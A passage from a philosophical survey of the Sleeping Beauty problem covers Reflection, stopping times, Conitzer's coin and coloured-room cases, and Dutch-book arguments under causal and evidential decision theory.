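Arntzenius pointed to another anomaly. Suppose the prisoner will give "clock B is accurate" probability 1/3 at 11:30. Under van Fraassen's original principle, he should therefore give it probability 1/3 now. But he will have that opinion at 11:30 only if clock A is accurate, so conditional on his having it then, the probability that B is accurate is 0. Arntzenius took this to mean that the prisoner doesn't trust his later beliefs. Halpern answered that the prisoner should trust every later belief he is aware of having, but can't recognise any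 of them as his 11:30 belief.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, made essentially the same point about recognising the time. They also argued against Arntzenius that neither conditioning nor Reflection is mandatory for a rational agent. Their diagnosis uses stopping times, which are times the agent can recognise when they arrive. In their setup, 11:30 is not a stopping time because the prisoner will be unsure at 11:30 whether it is 11:30. Their analysis assumes that the agent's information only gets finer over time, as it does with a clock and perfect recall. Halpern noted that his own analysis doesn't need this assumption.

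We can test the diagnosis by choosing a moment that the prisoner *can* recognise, such as when clock A reads 11:30. The light will be on in three of the four runs, and he will then give heads 1/3. It will be off in the other run, and he will then be certain of heads. His chances of seeing the light on or off now work perfectly well as weights:

3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2

Halpern got the same sum by changing the story. In his version, clock A shows the true time, and the light goes out according to the jailer's clock, which agrees with either A or B. The prisoner then always knows the time, and Reflection holds in its ordinary form. *Avoiding certain frustration, reflection, and the cable guy paradox* (2008) defends the related view that principles like Reflection must refer to the degrees of belief you expect to have, but need not name particular times when you will have them.

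The prisoner's case therefore gives no reason to abandon conditioning. But it does show that Corollary 4.4 is a weak constraint, since an agent can satisfy it while expecting her probability to move in a known direction, as long as its present value lies within the range of possible later values.

### Two coins

Conitzer's own example is a stronger objection to the HT rule. On Sunday the experimenters toss two fair coins. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday however they land, and as usual she can't remember Monday on Tuesday. On Monday she sees how coin one landed, and on Tuesday she sees how coin two landed. The coins look the same, so she can't use them to tell what day it is. When she sees heads, what probability should she assign to the two coins matching?

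The obvious probability that the coins match is 1/2, because one fair coin's result is no evidence about whether another fair coin landed the same way. The "Halfer Rule", which Conitzer argues against, gives 1/3. For run-based events it is the same as the HT rule, and Conitzer cites Halpern's paper as one place where it appears. If Beauty sees heads, she can rule out only tails-tails. The rule gives each of the three remaining runs probability 1/3, and the coins match in just one of them. By symmetry, she also gives a match 1/3 if she sees tails. On Sunday she gives a match 1/2, even though she knows she will give it 1/3 at every waking.

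The Elga rule gives the right answer in this case. It assigns equal weight to the four wakings with heads, of which two are in the heads-heads run, one is in heads-tails and one is in tails-heads. The coins match in two of the four, so the probability of a match stays at 1/2.

Conitzer then added a variant that is worse for the HT rule, in which the experimenter tells Beauty what day it is shortly after she sees the coin. If she saw heads and it is Monday, only heads-heads and heads-tails remain, so she assigns probability 1/2 to a match. She reaches the same probability for every other combination of coin and day. While she waits for the announcement, she assigns probability 1/3 to a match and knows that she will soon assign it 1/2, whatever she hears. Nobody puts her to sleep or interferes with her memory in between.

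None of this contradicts Corollary 4.4, because Beauty lacks perfect recall here, even if we leave her sleep out of the model. If she sees heads on Monday, her list of states is "before, heads". If she sees tails on Monday and heads on Tuesday, her list on Tuesday is "before, tails, heads". When she sees heads, she can't tell from her local state which list is correct. Halpern's method of keeping only the largest groups of runs also doesn't work, because the two groups overlap and neither contains the other. Seeing heads is compatible with the runs heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads, while seeing tails is compatible with tails-tails, heads-tails and tails-heads.

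But the example undercuts Halpern's conclusion that only the HT rule supports Reflection "in general". The drug and the uncertainty about the day are the same as in the original problem, yet here the Elga rule respects Reflection for the event in question and the HT rule violates it. In the original problem, the HT rule respects Reflection because waking excludes neither run, and this doesn't depend on perfect recall. If we put Beauty's sleep back into the model, she loses perfect recall, but both runs still pass through her waking set and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

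Halfers could instead adopt a rule that Conitzer considers, on which Beauty treats her current waking as a random choice from all her wakings in the actual run. She would then be certain to see heads if the coins landed heads-heads, and would have an even chance of seeing heads if they landed heads-tails or tails-heads. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a match after she sees heads is again 1/2. In the original problem, this rule still gives heads 1/2 on waking, but 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday, which is Lewis's answer. If the experimenters always tell her on Monday what day it is, then on Sunday she can foresee this rise, and Reflection fails again. Conitzer also notes that in another published case the rule makes two people with the same information disagree.

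### Adding the day Beauty sleeps through

Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that the thirder can keep both conditioning and Reflection. Like Hansen, Milano gives heads-and-Tuesday the same initial probability as each of the other three combinations of coin and day. Beauty's being awake then has probability 3/4, and conditioning on it gives heads a probability of 1/3.

The same model gives the halfer's answer under a different prior. If a is the prior probability that it is Monday given heads, the probability of heads given that Beauty is awake is a/(1 + a). This is 1/3 when a is 1/2, and 1/2 when a is 1. Milano therefore sees the dispute as one about prior probabilities, in which both sides accept conditioning.

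In Milano's model, the missing value above 1/2 is the probability of heads given that Beauty is asleep, which is 1. Given that she is awake, the probability of heads is 1/3. The weighted average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, as for the prisoner watching clock A.

The halfer objects that Beauty could never find herself asleep. Milano replies that people buying travel insurance give some probability to dying in a plane crash, though they could never learn that it had happened. Another worry is that Beauty is certain on Sunday that it is neither Monday nor Tuesday. Milano answers that she can still have probabilities conditional on its being one of those days, just as someone packing for Vienna can estimate how likely it is to be chilly when they are there.

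These replies make the model reasonable, but they also change which probabilities are compared. Halpern compared Beauty's actual probabilities on Sunday with those she has on waking, and the Elga rule still takes her from 1/2 to 1/3 without excluding either run. Milano starts from her probabilities on the supposition that the experiment is under way, before taking into account that she is awake. A thirder can say that this is the right starting point for conditioning, but Theorem 4.2 concerns the change from her actual Sunday probabilities.

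Milano's defence of Reflection is harder for Halpern to reject. When Beauty wakes on Monday, she doesn't know that it is Monday, and learning this would move her credence in heads from 1/3 back to 1/2. Monday isn't a stopping time, so on Sunday she need not adopt her Monday opinion. Halpern argued for the same reason that the prisoner need not defer to his 11:30 belief, and a thirder can apply this reasoning to Beauty.

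A halfer can reply that the cases differ. Beauty knows on Sunday that she will reach the waking state at least once, and she will recognise it even if she doesn't know the day. The prisoner is likewise certain to see the clocks at 10:30 and 11:30 with the light on, and when he does, he still assigns heads probability 1/2. The thirder assigns heads probability 1/3 in a state that Beauty was certain to reach. The thirder has to answer that Beauty will reach this state twice if the coin lands tails, so certainty that she will be in it at some time differs from certainty that she is in it now.

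## Frequencies and bets

Thirders often defend 1/3 by counting wakings, since only about a third of wakings follow heads in the long run. Halfers can defend 1/2 by counting experiments, since the coin lands heads in about half of them. Nobody disputes either frequency. Halpern observed that "half the trials" and "half the time" usually mean the same thing but differ in this problem.

Counting wakings and counting experiments always give the same frequencies when Beauty has a clock. If she has a calendar by the bed and the researchers run the experiment 1,000 times, she wakes on 1,000 Mondays, about half of them after heads, and on about 500 Tuesdays, all after tails. The two counts agree for each day because each experiment includes at most one waking on that day.

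Repeating the experiment can also change the halfer's answer. Suppose the researchers run it twice, and Beauty can't tell any of the wakings apart. If both coins land heads, all her wakings follow heads. If one lands heads and the other tails, one of her three wakings follows heads, and if both land tails, none do. Under the HT rule with an equal split, her probability that the current experiment's coin landed heads is the average of these fractions over the four equally likely runs, (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/4 = 5/12. As the series gets longer, this probability falls towards 1/3. A halfer can therefore accept 1/3 for a waking in a long series and still answer 1/2 when there is only one coin.

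### Three betting games

Another common way to measure someone's probabilities is to see which bets they accept. Halpern described three games in which Beauty guesses how the coin landed. In one, she wins $1 for every correct guess. In another, she can win at most $1 per experiment, so after tails she gets $1 if she says "tails" at both wakings and 50 cents if she says it at only one. In the last, she gets to guess at only one waking, and if the coin lands tails, someone else chooses which. Her expected winnings are:

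| Game | Always says "heads" | Always says "tails" | Odds that suit the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for every correct guess | $0.50 | $1.00 | tails twice as likely as heads |
| At most $1 per experiment | $0.50 | $0.50 | even |
| One guess, at one waking | $0.50 | $0.50 | even |

When every correct guess pays, halfers should say "tails" too. They think heads and tails are equally likely, but a guess of "tails" wins twice if it is right. They would be indifferent only if a correct guess of "heads" paid $2. So we can't tell from Beauty's choice in this game whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

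In the game with a single guess, a thirder who knows the rules will accept even odds, as a halfer will, so the game doesn't favour halfers. Halpern thought it suited a Beauty who wants to be right "now", perhaps because nobody will offer her the bet again. The thirder accepts even odds because the offer is evidence. Beauty is certain to get it at her only waking after heads, but gets it at only one of her two wakings after tails. If q is the chance that it comes on Monday after tails, the thirder's three points, which were equally likely before the offer, now have weights 1, q and 1 − q, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

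### Two books that each cost Beauty $5

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept individually but that together guarantee them a loss. Philosophers often treat being open to a Dutch book as a sign that a person's probabilities are inconsistent. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers, and Halpern answered with one against thirders.

In Hitchcock's Dutch book, Beauty pays $15 on Sunday for a bet that returns $30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking, she pays $10 for a bet that returns $20 if the coin landed heads. Both prices look fair to someone who gives heads probability 1/2.

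In Halpern's Dutch book, Beauty pays $15 on Sunday for a bet that returns $30 on heads. At each waking, the bookie offers her a bet that costs $20 and returns $30 on tails. If she accepts this second bet twice, she pays and collects only once. The $20 price looks fair to someone who gives tails probability 2/3, since 2/3 × $30 = $20.

| | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's Sunday bet | −$15 | +$15 |
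| Hitchcock's waking bets | +$10 | −$20 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |
| Halpern's Sunday bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| Halpern's waking bet | −$20 | +$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, objected that the Dutch book against thirders depends on deception. If the bookie sells the waking bet only on Monday, a Beauty who knows this can infer that it is Monday, and she will refuse the bet because her probability of tails drops to 1/2. If he sells it on both days, she gains $5 if the coin lands tails. This is a good objection to a bet sold separately at each waking. But Halpern's waking bet is offered at every waking and counts once, under rules that Beauty knows, so the bookie doesn't have to hide anything.

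Both books have another weakness, which is that the value of a waking bet depends on the number of wakings. A halfer who notices that she will lose Hitchcock's bet twice after tails values it at 1/2 × $10 + 1/2 × (−$20) = −$5 and refuses it. Halpern's bet wins only $10 in total after tails, so a thirder can credit each of the two wakings with $5. She then values the bet at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $5 = −$10/3 and refuses it too.

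### Evidence and causes

Whether Beauty should do these sums depends on which decision theory she should follow. Under evidential decision theory, she chooses the option that would be the best news, so she treats her present choice as evidence of what she does at any other waking. Under causal decision theory, she counts only what her present choice causes, and accepting a bet today doesn't cause her to accept one on another day.

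Beauty has the same information at every waking, so she can expect to answer the same way each time. An evidential halfer therefore expects to lose $20 on Hitchcock's waking bets after tails, and refuses. A causal halfer weighs a $10 gain against a $10 loss and thinks the bet is fair. If the bookie improves the terms by a cent, she will accept it.

Briggs concluded that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. We can see why by asking how much weight Beauty gives to a dollar at each waking after tails, if a dollar after heads has weight 1:

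| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1 | 2 |
| Evidential | 2 | 4 |

Thirders double the weight of tails through their probabilities, and evidential theorists double it through the payoffs. Judged on Sunday, tails should have twice the weight of heads, because Beauty will collect the dollar twice. A causal halfer doesn't double the weight at all, which makes her vulnerable to Hitchcock's Dutch book. An evidential thirder doubles it twice, and Briggs constructed a Dutch book against her. It combines Halpern's Sunday bet with a waking bet that loses $20 after heads and wins $5 at each waking after tails. She expects to win $10 in total after tails, so she values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = 0 and considers it fair. Together, the Sunday and waking bets again lose her $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

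Halpern's Dutch book works against a thirder who follows evidential decision theory, for the same reason, but not against one who follows causal decision theory. The causal thirder will refuse his waking bet if she thinks she might also accept it at the other waking, because accepting it again after tails would gain her nothing.

Briggs also proved that the causal thirder and the evidential halfer are safe from all Dutch books of this kind. The proof compares them with an imaginary person who bets only once in each run, at stakes that reflect the expected number of wakings. Paul Teller had shown that such a person is safe if she updates by conditioning. Any Dutch book against Beauty would yield one against this person.

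### Is it irrational to lose the $5?

A halfer who prefers causal decision theory could simply accept the loss. Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, argued that losing money for certain doesn't make her irrational. In his version, the waking bet wins $60 after heads and loses $40 after tails. Whatever she does at the other waking, a causal halfer expects to be $10 better off if she accepts now:

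| | If she accepts at the other waking | If she refuses at the other waking |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts now | −$10 | +$10 |
| Refuses now | −$20 | $0 |

Beauty would do better to refuse at both wakings than to accept at both, but she can't control both. Schwarz compared this to a prisoner's dilemma against a clone, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Causal decision theorists already accept that two rational players can do badly in that dilemma. Schwarz then added a Sunday bet that loses $65 after heads and wins $75 after tails, which turns Beauty's expected loss into a certain loss of $5.

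One reader objected that the clones in an ordinary dilemma care about different things, while Beauty's money all goes to the same person. Schwarz replied that the table already includes her winnings from both wakings, and accepting is still better. This seems right, but the table uses a probability of 1/2 for heads. With a thirder's probabilities, accepting now would have an expected cost of 2/3 × $40 − 1/3 × $60, or about $6.67, whatever she did at the other waking. The dilemma therefore arises only for a halfer. It explains how she could be rational and still lose, but a thirder can say that her probabilities are wrong.

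Other halfers reject causal decision theory instead. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) accepts that Hitchcock's Dutch book works against a halfer who uses causal decision theory, but argues that the theory doesn't suit the Sleeping Beauty problem.

### The white, black and grey rooms

Evidential decision theory also has trouble when Beauty's wakings don't all look the same. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) describes a case in which she always wakes on both days. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. The four possible sequences are white-grey, white-black, black-white and black-grey, each with probability 1/4.

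On Sunday, Beauty can pay $20 for a bet that returns $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a bet that returns $33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she takes every bet, she loses $2 whatever the colour of Tuesday's room. If it is grey, she wins $22 on Sunday's bet and loses $24 on Monday's. If it isn't, she loses $20 on Sunday's bet and wins $9 on each of the two later ones.

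If Beauty wakes in a white room, she can rule out only the black-grey sequence. Each of the other sequences has exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders agree that the probability of no grey room is 2/3. A causal decision theorist refuses the waking bet because its expected return, 2/3 × $33 = $22, is less than its cost.

An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she would surely accept in a black one too, since the bets are symmetrical. If there is no grey room, she will win $9 twice. Her expected gain is 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she accepts. She mistakenly counts the black-room bets that win but leaves out the one that loses, because seeing white has already ruled out black-grey. On Sunday, she would have expected to lose $3 by always accepting.

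Briggs's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Beauty could escape by denying that her choice in a white room tells her anything about her choice in a black one. Conitzer found this implausible, and noted that we could add a brain scan showing that the room's colour doesn't affect how she decides.

The coloured-rooms Dutch book is a serious problem for halfers who rely on evidential decision theory to escape Hitchcock's book. Halfers and thirders assign the same probabilities in the coloured rooms, so it isn't an argument against giving heads 1/2. But a causal thirder avoids both books, while a halfer is vulnerable to one or the other.

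### Selling a bet on Monday

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, had doubts about Hitchcock's argument and proposed a new Dutch book for 1/3. It works against Lewis, who gave heads 2/3 once Beauty learns that it is Monday. For example, the bookie could sell her Hitchcock's $15 bet on tails on Sunday. On Monday he tells her the day and sells her a $20 bet that returns $30 on heads. She loses $5 however the coin lands, since she loses $15 and wins $10 on heads, and wins $15 and loses $20 on tails.

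Evidential decision theory can't protect Lewis's view from the Dutch book, because Beauty knows she will be offered the Monday bet only once. But someone who follows the HT rule assigns heads a probability of 1/2 after learning that it is Monday, and won't pay more than $15 for the bet. So the Dutch book supports 1/3 over Lewis's view, but not over Halpern's.

The bookie can still exploit a causal halfer who follows the HT rule with an equal split if he sells the bet before naming the day. At each waking, he offers the same $20 bet on heads and promises a refund if the day is Tuesday. She thinks the bet is fair because she values it at 1/2 × $10 − 1/4 × $20 = 0, but together with the Sunday bet it loses her $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. An evidential halfer would refuse it, since accepting means that she will lose $20 if the coin landed tails, whichever day it is.

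### Plans made in advance

Game theorists ask whether Beauty would stick to the best plan she could make on Sunday. Tewolde and colleagues call a plan an equilibrium if she never has reason to change what she does in one information set, given what she does in the others. The best advance plan is always an equilibrium for an evidential decision theorist who uses generalised double halfing. Every equilibrium for her is also an equilibrium for a causal decision theorist who uses generalised thirding.

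An evidential halfer can do better than a causal thirder in some bets. Suppose Beauty wins $10 if the coin lands tails and she presses a button at both wakings, and nothing otherwise. A causal thirder who plans never to press has no reason to start, because a single press wins nothing. An evidential halfer with the same plan changes it, because she reasons that if she presses now, she presses both times.

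Problems of this kind disappear if Beauty's total winnings are the sum of what she wins at each waking. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that a causal thirder then always maximises her expected total, whereas a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. The same paper mentions a more complex game from 2013. Shaw, who designed it, argued that the halfer chooses correctly in this game and the thirder doesn't, under either decision theory.

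Bets therefore test probabilities together with a decision theory and a payment rule. In 2016 Teddy Seidenfeld and co-authors reached a related conclusion about the probabilities themselves, tracing the rival answers to different modelling assumptions.

In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2025), Schwarz is still a halfer, but he thinks the answer depends on whether any rules tie what we should believe now to what we believed before. He considers halfing the most plausible answer if such rules exist, and thirding follows if they don't. Thirders who reject such rules therefore have difficulty using Hitchcock's Dutch book. It combines a Sunday bet with later ones, so it shows a fault in Beauty's beliefs only if her beliefs at different times have to fit together.
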